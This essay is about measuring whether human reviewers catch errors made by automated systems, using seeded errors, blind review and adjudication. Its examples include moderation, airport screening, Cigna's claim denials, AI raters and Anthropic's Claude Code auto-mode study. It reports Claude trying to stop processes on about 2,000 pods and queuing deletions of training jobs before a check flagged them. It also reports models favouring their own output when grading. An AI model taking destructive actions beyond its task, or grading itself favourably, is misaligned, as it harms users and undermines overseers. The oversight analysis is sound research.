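TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). In August 2025, the company had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900. Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so the training examples may include errors that those reviewers accepted from earlier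 software.

Automating moderation has benefits. The job leaves many people traumatised, and TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took over more of that work. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. But employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describe wrongful removals, trouble with languages other than English, and teams cut to two-thirds or half their former size.

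Meta and its employees could both be right, since an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. But the claim that a model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people depends on someone deciding the right answer for each post. If those answers came from reviewers who had seen the model's label, the comparison would favour the model.

This matters even more for *prevalence*, Meta's estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules, because it comes from labelled samples and doesn't depend on complaints. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, rather than to any change in what people posted.

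According to the same report, Meta will start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the samples makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes posts, the estimate will not include those mistakes. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* quotes Meta as saying that human experts will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" its AI systems. Their oversight would help if they label some of the samples without seeing the AI's answers.

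### How wrong labels return to the model

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. Moderators see every label, catch 20 of the errors and never override a correct label, so their override rate is 2%. A company that treats their final decisions as the truth will conclude that the classifier's error rate is 2%, when it is really 10%. The 80 errors that moderators missed go into the training data as if a person had confirmed them, so 8% of the new labels are wrong.

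The next model's error rate may fall from 10% to 8%, but only if the model can distinguish the corrected posts from the uncorrected ones. Suppose all 100 errors involve a new slur that the classifier labels harmless. The training data now contain 80 of these posts marked harmless and 20 marked as hate speech. If nothing else distinguishes them, a model trained to choose the likelier label will still label them all harmless, and its error rate will stay at 10%. Moderators would have to catch more than half of the errors for the hate speech labels to outnumber the harmless ones.

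The apparent error rate can also affect how carefully people check. Say the real error rate does fall to 8%, and managers, encouraged by the 2% figure, give moderators less time for each post. If the moderators then catch only a tenth of the errors, their override rate falls to 0.8%. The classifier's apparent error rate has fallen by 60%, but its real error rate has fallen by only 20%, and 7.2% of the labels sent back for training are still wrong.

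Large platforms have checks that could expose this. Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. Before fully launching a new tool, it records what the tool would have done and has people assess the results. But if an auditor sees the original label and also catches only a fifth of the errors, they would find 16 of the remaining 80. The company's estimated error rate would rise from 2% to 3.6%, still far below the true rate of 10%.

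### Hiding the label on a random sample

The company can break the loop by choosing some posts at random and hiding the classifier's label from moderators until they have decided. If the moderators were always right, they would disagree with the classifier on about 100 posts per 1,000, compared with 20 when they could see its label. A sample of 1,000 would usually put the error rate between 8% and 12%, which is precise enough to show that 2% is too low.

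Moderators also make mistakes. Suppose each post has two possible labels, and moderators who can't see the classifier's label choose the wrong one 5% of the time, whether or not the classifier was right. They would disagree with the classifier on about 140 posts. The classifier would be wrong on 95 of these and the moderator on the other 45. A policy specialist could settle the disagreements without knowing which label came from the classifier. This would miss only the 5 posts that the classifier and the moderator both got wrong, so the classifier's estimated error rate would be 9.5%.

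The company should set aside some of these labels for testing new models. Otherwise it might train a model on labels that contain the old model's errors and then score it as correct for reproducing them. Adding the rest to the training data would do little. If 1,000 correct labels joined 99,000 ordinary ones, the share of wrong labels would fall only from 8% to 7.9%. The company would gain more by finding the kinds of post on which people and the classifier keep disagreeing, such as those with the new slur, and having moderators relabel all posts of those kinds without seeing the classifier's answer.

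Random samples work badly for rare violations. Meta estimates that violent and graphic content made up about 0.15% of what people saw on Facebook in late 2025, so 1,000 randomly chosen views would include only one or two examples. The company would need to sample more heavily from posts the classifier scored as suspicious or borderline, then adjust the results accordingly. Larger samples also take moderators away from the main queue. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, found that checking more of the classifier's decisions reduced errors in identifying violations, and treats sample size as a trade-off.

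Moderators could also guess the label if only suspicious posts reached them, so the sample should include some that the classifier had cleared. Protecting moderators from distressing material makes it harder to hide the label. Some platforms' software turns upsetting videos black and white, which researchers say is better for moderators' mental health, but this also shows moderators how the software classified the video. A company could show the whole sample in black and white, though moderators would then find it harder to recognise blood.

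## Tests that show whether reviewers catch errors

A company that hides a classifier's label from moderators learns how often the classifier is wrong, but not how many errors moderators catch when they can see the label. To measure that, it can plant errors in the ordinary queue or ask independent experts to recheck decisions moderators have already made.

Tests like these cost more than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that an auditor with a checklist can confirm that staff have heard about automation bias and that the software has a stop button. The auditor still won't know whether anyone notices a wrong output. The paper suggests testing where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

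### Seeded errors

A tester can estimate the catch rate by mixing seeded errors in with real cases and measuring the share of seeded errors that reviewers override. The tester doesn't need to know how often the model is wrong in general.

Suppose a tester plants 60 errors in each queue of the two hypothetical teams that overrode 5% of outputs. Team A, which catches 41% of errors, would catch about 25 of them, and Team B, which catches 5%, would catch about 3. Chance could change either count by several errors, but the teams would very rarely end up with similar counts.

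If reviewers catch none of the 60 planted errors, their catch rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A team that catches 5% of errors would miss all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). If reviewers catch 30 of the 60, their catch rate is 50%, give or take 13 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about four times as many planted errors.

| Errors planted | Highest likely catch rate if reviewers catch none | Margin if they catch half |
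|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | ±22 points |
| 60 | 5% | ±13 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | ±7 points |
| 400 | 0.7% | ±5 points |

These figures are for a whole team. If 20 reviewers share 60 planted errors, each sees three, and someone who normally catches half of all errors would miss all three one time in eight.

The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought of. An office that plants wrong birth dates won't learn whether reviewers notice when a model has ignored a doctor's letter. Real errors from earlier audits make better test material, as does an accident like Allegheny County's display fault. The tester should also plant some correct outputs that look wrong, to estimate the false override rate.

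If software filters the cases first, a test's result depends on where the tester plants the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and people. Planting errors directly in the human queue would test the reviewers but would miss any errors that the monitor fails to send them.

### False threats in airport baggage

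Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Their software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. Like reviewers whose model is nearly always right, screeners are looking for something that rarely appears.

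*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest published test of the method. They analysed about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the false images also found more of the real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test.

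Scores on the planted images therefore give some measure of how well screeners find real items, but they overstate it, because the screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners or to follow performance over time, but it shouldn't assume that a screener who scores 90% would find 90% of real weapons.

Scoring individual screeners took many images. A test's *reliability* measures how consistently it ranks people, from 0 (pure chance) to 1. Buser and colleagues cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.7 for a first impression and 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. On average, a screener had to see 125 false images in six months for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, and 214 to reach 0.8.

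The number of images needed to measure screeners reliably grew as scores rose, because when nearly everyone finds nearly everything, the remaining differences between screeners are mostly luck. In the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.8 took 324 images per screener, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and they advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

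In the EU, screeners who score too low have to take more training, and some airports add rewards or penalties, which gives screeners a reason to press the button more often. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that, among 333 cabin baggage screeners, the share of bags flagged when no false image was present ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener near the top of that range would find more false guns without being better at recognizing them. Screening of checked baggage partly solves this, because the system can show whole false bags, including harmless ones, and count false alarms.

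### Test cases that reviewers recognise

A false image can have flaws that reveal it is fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 false images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on these tests while becoming worse at finding real weapons.

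When reviewers recognise planted errors as tests, the measured catch rate is inflated. Suppose reviewers recognise 12 of 60 planted errors as tests and override all of them, then catch 12 of the other 48. The tester would record a catch rate of 40%, even though the reviewers caught only 25% of the errors they thought were real.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, tests its analysts with invented cases that its quality staff submit as ordinary police work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as invented. An analyst who spots one gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for an invented one pays $1. Analysts have to explain what gave the case away so the quality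 staff can fix the problem.

Forensic examiners' explanations of how they recognized test cases show how hard it is to fool experts. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to pass for a police officer's, so quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. A firearms examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. In an office, reviewers might recognize an invented benefit claim because the file has no spelling mistakes.

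Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring, but a test that everyone passes may be too easy to reveal much. The quality staff also made mistakes. They once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and an employer that trusted its answer key would have marked the analyst wrong for correctly reporting both drugs.

Announced tests would avoid this trouble, but *Blind testing in firearms* warns that they may overstate accuracy because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on announced tests.

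### Errors too rare to hold attention

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The same thing seems to happen to specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed a cancer that doctors had confirmed or could see in hindsight. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed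 earlier. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

A training session in which every third output is wrong will therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work. Planting errors in that work can distort the result in the same way. If a model is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the tester plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see five times as many errors as before and may become more alert. Airports plant test items partly to keep screeners alert, but an employer that wants to know how reviewers normally perform has to plant errors slowly. Evans and colleagues did this with 50 cancers, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

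### Fake cases in live care

The mammography study was fairly safe because the radiologists read images in batches, hours or days after the patients had gone home. The researchers gave each planted case an invented name and record number, and the system blocked any official report on it. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned then that the case was a test. All 14 had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case.

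A false sepsis alert would be far more dangerous. If a tester sent one for a real patient, a nurse might give fluids the patient didn't need, and the tester would have only seconds to intervene. An alert for an invented patient would avoid that but would send staff to an empty bed while real patients waited. Hospitals can test how staff respond to these alerts in a simulator, though staff will know it's a test.

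Even in slower work, a planted error needs safeguards both before and after the reviewer sees it. If a reviewer accepts a false recommendation to cut off someone's benefits, the office has to stop the letter from going out. Cases about invented people are safer than altered recommendations about real ones, because a failed safeguard harms nobody directly, though the invented cases can still put false information into records. In Houston, the fake fingerprint cases involve only burglaries and other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes in a local database and doesn't send them to state or federal ones.

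### Blind review

Blind review, in which the employer hides the model's output on a random sample of cases, also measures what reviewers can do unaided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends checking this regularly because people who only approve a machine's work may lose the skill to do it themselves.

The result is most useful when compared with the catch rate from ordinary work. Suppose reviewers who can't see the output reach the right answer in 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong, but reviewers who can see it override only 30% of its errors. Reviewers evidently know enough to catch most of the errors, so more training in the subject would do little. The 50-point gap must come from automation bias, lack of effort or pressure to agree.

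To separate the effect of pressure from other causes, the employer could promise that for a random set of cases no manager will ever see who overrode the model. If the catch rate on those cases rose to 60%, reviewers' fear of managers seeing their overrides would explain 30 points of the 50-point gap. The test only works if reviewers believe the promise.

The employer can also have reviewers record an answer before they see the model's output, then let them change it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's and calculates how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If a reviewer switched in 45 of 60 cases where the AI was right and 30 of 40 where it was wrong, both rates are 75%, so the reviewer isn't telling good advice from bad. Scoring reviewers on agreement would spoil this test, since they would try to predict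 the model's answer.

Blinding also helps when the first opinion comes from a person. Firearms examiners in Houston normally see a colleague's conclusion before they verify it. The laboratory hid that conclusion in 40 cases, and the two examiners disagreed in eight. They settled all eight by discussion. Hundl and colleagues don't report how often examiners disagree when they can see the first answer, so we can't tell how many of the eight disagreements an ordinary check would have missed.

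Comparing reviewers' accuracy with and without the AI's output may not reveal a change in the kinds of mistakes they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. They worked with no AI, with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, or with tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes. In a criminal investigation, that could mean more false accusations at the same accuracy. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. The participants were online volunteers solving puzzles, so the shift may be larger or smaller among investigators.

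Blind review fails if reviewers can infer the model's output from a case's place in a queue sorted by risk. Blind review also takes longer, and someone still has to settle the disagreements.

### Independent adjudication

An adjudicator decides a finished case afresh without seeing what the model or the reviewer chose. The errors that reviewers missed are all among the cases where they agreed with the model, so an adjudicator who receives only overrides won't find them. Many employers would naturally send only overrides, since those look like the disputes.

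Suppose Team A has made 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are overrides. Adjudicators take a random 200 overrides and 400 agreements. They side with the reviewer in 164 of the 200 overrides (82%), and they find that both the reviewer and the model were wrong in 25 of the 400 agreements (6.25%). The employer can then scale up each sample:

| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 overrides | 410 | 90 |
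| 9,500 agreements | 594 | 8,906 |
| Total | 1,004 | 8,996 |

The catch rate is 410 out of 1,004, or 41%, and the false override rate is 90 out of 8,996, or 1%. If the adjudicators had checked only the overrides, the employer would know that 82% of them were right but would not know about the 594 errors that the reviewers missed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from those 25 cases. Because of sampling error, the true share of wrong agreements could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%, and the true catch rate from about 33% to 53%. An employer with money for more adjudication should therefore spend it on cases where reviewers agreed with the model.

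Adjudicators also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the results substantially because there are so many correct agreements they could wrongly reject. If they are wrong 5% of the time, they will reject about 10.6% of the agreements instead of 6.25%, and Team A's catch rate will appear to be 28%. A second adjudicator should check each agreement that the first one rejects.

Adjudicators' findings also depend on what they know about the outcome. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person checking the old scan knows that the patient later had cancer. Similarly, an adjudicator who knows that a released defendant disappeared will probably find warning signs in the file.

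Some cases have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews, where the supplier has set minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard of fairness. It isn't clear that an employer's reviewers have to accept that standard. If they reject it, an adjudicator who accepts it will record their overrides as errors. If two adjudicators worked separately and often disagreed, that would at least show that the problem lies in the standard.

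### Review time and Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can prove that nobody read the file. At the American insurer Cigna, for example, a system called PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't cover. A Cigna doctor then signs the denial. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

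One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending even one minute on each would have taken about a year of full-time work. ProPublica also reports that doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna first told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the review happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said that the software automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it checked, and that PxDx denials were less than 1% of all claims. Cigna added that most patients didn't have to pay when a claim was denied, but it didn't mention the 1.2 seconds in the statement.

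Most of that reply concerns how much harm the denials did, and an unpaid vitamin test is admittedly less serious than a shortened stay in a nursing home. Whether the software counts as AI makes no difference to whether a doctor reviewed its output. Cigna's best defence would be that the codes are enough to decide a claim without the patient's file. But in one case ProPublica followed, an outside doctor read the patient's record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

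A long review time is much weaker evidence that a reviewer read the file than a short time is that they didn't, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Average times can also mislead. Someone who accepts 90 cases in one second each and spends five minutes on each of the other ten averages about 31 seconds, which might look acceptable. A better measure is the share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the relevant page.

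An employer could set that minimum by planting errors and varying the time reviewers have to find them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a similar test on an AI model that checked drafts against companies' financial statements, but varied how many figures the model could look up. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Results for people may differ, but an employer that found a similar pattern would know roughly how many more errors reviewers would miss if it cut their time.

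Managers may also want speed. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, reviewed denials prepared by nurses. In an account republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, she said that colleagues who kept up with the targets called their method "click and close". Cigna replied that its doctors must not rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

### Patterns in the override log

Employers can find other warning signs in records they already keep. If a model gives reliable confidence scores, reviewers should override its low-confidence outputs more often. Suppose 5% of its high-confidence outputs and 40% of its low-confidence outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of all errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs would override about 4% of the high-confidence outputs and 21% of the low-confidence ones. If reviewers actually override 3% of each group, they probably aren't distinguishing between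 the two.

A bad software update provides a similar check. If the employer learns that an update made the model worse between March and May, it can see whether reviewers overrode the model more often in those months. If they didn't, that suggests they missed the additional errors. A rise doesn't prove that they reviewed well, because they may have heard about the problem and started overriding at random, or they may have overridden every output with a low confidence score.

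Reviewers' override rates can also be suspiciously similar. If 20 people each review 500 randomly assigned cases and override 5% on average, chance alone should put most of their rates between about 3% and 7%. If all 20 rates fall between 4.8% and 5.2%, the reviewers are probably aiming for a target, possibly an unwritten one. A wide spread suggests that reviewers have different standards, but it doesn't show whose are better. As the pretrial officers showed, some disagreement is never logged.

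### Ability and willingness

An employer that knows its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate can use signal detection theory to help decide whether to improve their ability to spot errors (*d′*) or change their willingness to act (the criterion). Langer and colleagues argued in 2024 that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. To test whether reviewers catch unfair outputs, the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness.

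In the example below, an employer scores reviewers on how often they agree with a model that is wrong 10% of the time. The employer then either drops the score or keeps it and trains the reviewers better.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | *d′* | Criterion | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the agreement score | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.9% |
| Score dropped | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 9.4% |
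| Better training, score kept | 45% | 0.3% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 5.8% |

Removing the agreement score doubles the catch rate without making reviewers better at spotting errors. They act on weaker suspicions, and the total number of mistakes goes up.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *F* the harm of a false override and *M* the harm of a missed error. A reviewer should override when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one:

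(1 − e)/e × F/M

With an error rate of 10% and equal harms, the best threshold is a ratio of nine. In the example, reviewers override at a ratio of about 13 with the score and about three without it, so they are too reluctant with the score and too eager without it. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a false override, the best threshold is three, and the employer was right to drop the score.

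In a small test, reviewers may wrongly override none of the correct outputs, which makes the false override rate zero and *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count of false overrides and one to the total, so 0 out of 60 becomes 0.5 out of 61, or 0.8%. Obvious planted errors will also make anyone's *d′* look high.

### What to score instead of agreement

Reviewers can game every alternative to an agreement score, though most of the alternatives at least make them look at the case.

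| What the employer scores | How a reviewer could raise the score without better review | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Override anything unusual, or learn to recognise the tests | Plant correct outputs that look wrong, and retire tests that people recognise |
| Matches with blind adjudicators | Learn the adjudicators' habits and copy them | Rotate adjudicators and have two decide separately |
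| Few defects found after approval | Choose whichever answer hides its mistakes, or don't report defects | Have someone else search a random sample |
| Time spent per case | Leave the file open | Use time only to find impossibly fast decisions |
| Written reasons | Paste in stock phrases or have a chatbot write them | Read a sample of reasons alongside the files |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking whether people find defects during review, afterwards or once the product is in use. If reviewers find 60 defects and others find 40 more later, review caught 60% of the known ones. But if nobody looks for defects after approval, review will appear to have caught 100%.

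The most defensible score combines planted errors with planted correct outputs and weights missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs by the harm they do. Most employers should score the team rather than each reviewer. At the airport, a fair score for one person took more than 200 planted images in six months, and few offices could plant that many cases without reviewers noticing. If a reviewer misses three planted errors, the employer should discuss those cases with them rather than cut their bonus. A bonus for accuracy may not work either, since the one that Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checkers had little effect overall.

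Managers also have reason to cheat, because a low catch rate makes them look bad. At San Francisco's airport, officials and a security company tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and warned screeners before the testers arrived, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*. In 2006, officials of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, sent a message describing the test methods and one of the testers to about 388 users of an internal email system. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) traced the message to airline security staff. Houston's laboratory reduces this risk by having its quality staff report directly to senior management, separately from the analysts they test.

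The people who run the tests also need the power to get problems fixed. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that the TSA had improved its covert testing, but that its new process for dealing with the weaknesses it found hadn't fully worked.

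## Human review inside AI laboratories

Few organisations publish the results of seeded-error tests on their reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is an exception. In a test reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people asked to approve an AI's actions on a computer caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Laboratories also rely on people to rate their models' answers and review the code those models write, but there is less public evidence about how many errors these people catch.

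### Rating a model's answers

A rater usually sees a question and two answers to it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article in which a worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, describes choosing the answer that best fitted the guidelines and rating it on any rules it broke. Occasionally she had to try to stump the model instead.

Laboratories use ratings like these to train models or to compare them. Suppose a rater prefers a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug. If the laboratory trains a model on that choice, the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. If the laboratory uses the rating only to compare models, the mistake makes the model that wrote the answer look better than it is.

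Raters' accounts are mostly about speed. An older Search Engine Land report, *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, describes raters who had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task. Some said they guessed because they had no time to check technical answers. In 2023 a worker for another contractor, Appen, wrote to the US Congress warning that the pace would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

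Some raters also judge answers on subjects they don't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) reports that Google responded to criticism of this by saying raters could assess the parts they understood and comment on things like formatting. That is reasonable if the record shows which parts they assessed. If it contains only an overall preference, the laboratory can't tell whether the rater checked the facts or only the formatting.

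A rater who picks one of two answers isn't overriding a model, because no model has recommended either. An employer could still score agreement by comparing the rater's choices with those of an AI grader. There seems to be no public account of a laboratory or contractor doing this. The closest is a WIRED report, summarised by Business Standard, on internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic is training a Google AI system that could take over its raters' work. GlobalLogic would be training the system to copy raters, not scoring raters against it, but a company with such a system could easily use it to grade the raters it kept.

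Scoring raters on agreement with each other, rather than with the model, can also penalize someone for being right when most colleagues are wrong. But people who work separately don't all make the model's mistakes.

### Why a model makes a poor answer key

Models tend to favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI grader with that preference would mark raters down for correctly choosing the person's work.

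Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a laboratory's model and one from a person. The model's answer is better in 600 pairs and the person's in 400. The same model then grades the raters, and it wrongly picks its own answer in 250 of those 400 pairs but judges the rest correctly. A rater who judged every pair correctly would agree with the grader 75% of the time. A rater who learned to recognise the model's style and always chose the model's answer would agree 85% of the time.

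In a hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), language models also preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The bias against résumés written by people was particularly large.

A model may sometimes prefer its own answer because the answer is better. It may also favour a certain style, both when it writes and when it judges other answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses both explanations, but cites research in which models still favoured their own judgments, and those of related models, after researchers accounted for quality.

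A more capable grader wouldn't necessarily be fairer. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. A grader from an unrelated family of models should be less likely to favour the laboratory's own models, but the laboratory would still have to check it against careful human judgments, which it could use to score the raters directly.

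### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's *agent* for programmers, a model that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. When Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative, its default was to ask the user to approve or reject every file change and every command beforehand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

A mistaken approval can do damage within seconds. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computer cluster runs software). It also queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

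Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. These users don't lose pay for rejecting a command. Their attention slips because each prompt interrupts their work and takes effort to review, not because they are rewarded for agreeing.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts that ask them to allow a command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

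The 97% figure doesn't prove this by itself, since Anthropic also thinks most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands. Plans are also easier to reject for reasons unrelated to safety. A user may turn down a sound plan because they wanted a different feature, but few people care how Claude lists the files in a folder.

The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Suppose Claude runs 600 commands without asking and requests approval for another 400, of which the user approves 388. The approval rate is 97%, but the user was asked about only 40% of the commands.

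### One dangerous command per session

For its seeded-error test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

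The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The reviewers' rejections probably weren't random. If they rejected ordinary commands as often as Claude Code's users do, about 3% of the time, they were more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous one. They could sometimes tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but either they rarely rejected the commands they recognized as dangerous or they rarely examined the commands at all.

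Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports how many commands only the classifier or only the person stopped, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

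The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The other 110, about 10% of the total, got past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposed measuring this kind of figure. These results don't show that a second check by a person is always useless, because a person who saw only the few commands that mattered might look harder at each one.

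Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode rejected harmless commands in the experiment, which leaves a large gap in the comparison. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a block, so auto mode lets most work continue, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

The testers also had little to lose. A programmer might take more care with their own files than with a stranger's test project, or less if they had used Claude for months without an accident.

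Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those approving by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. In addition, a model graded the harm, and it may have failed to recognize some of the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier.

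In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. When the mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

Users' approval rate for requests the classifier has blocked would be much more informative than the 97%, since more of those requests probably should be refused. If users approved 97% of those too, asking them would mostly let blocked requests through. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their products run on. Reviewers may do better at that than the testers did, because such requests are rarer and obviously matter, but the experiment didn't test this.

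### Reviewing code that a model wrote

Software companies usually have an engineer review a *pull request*, a finished set of changes to a program, before adding it to the product. The reviewer sees the lines the author added and removed, and can approve them, ask for changes or reject them. When the author is an AI, the reviewer may see none of the work that led to the request. At Nuro, another of Anthropic's customers, research agents work overnight and submit their pull requests by morning.

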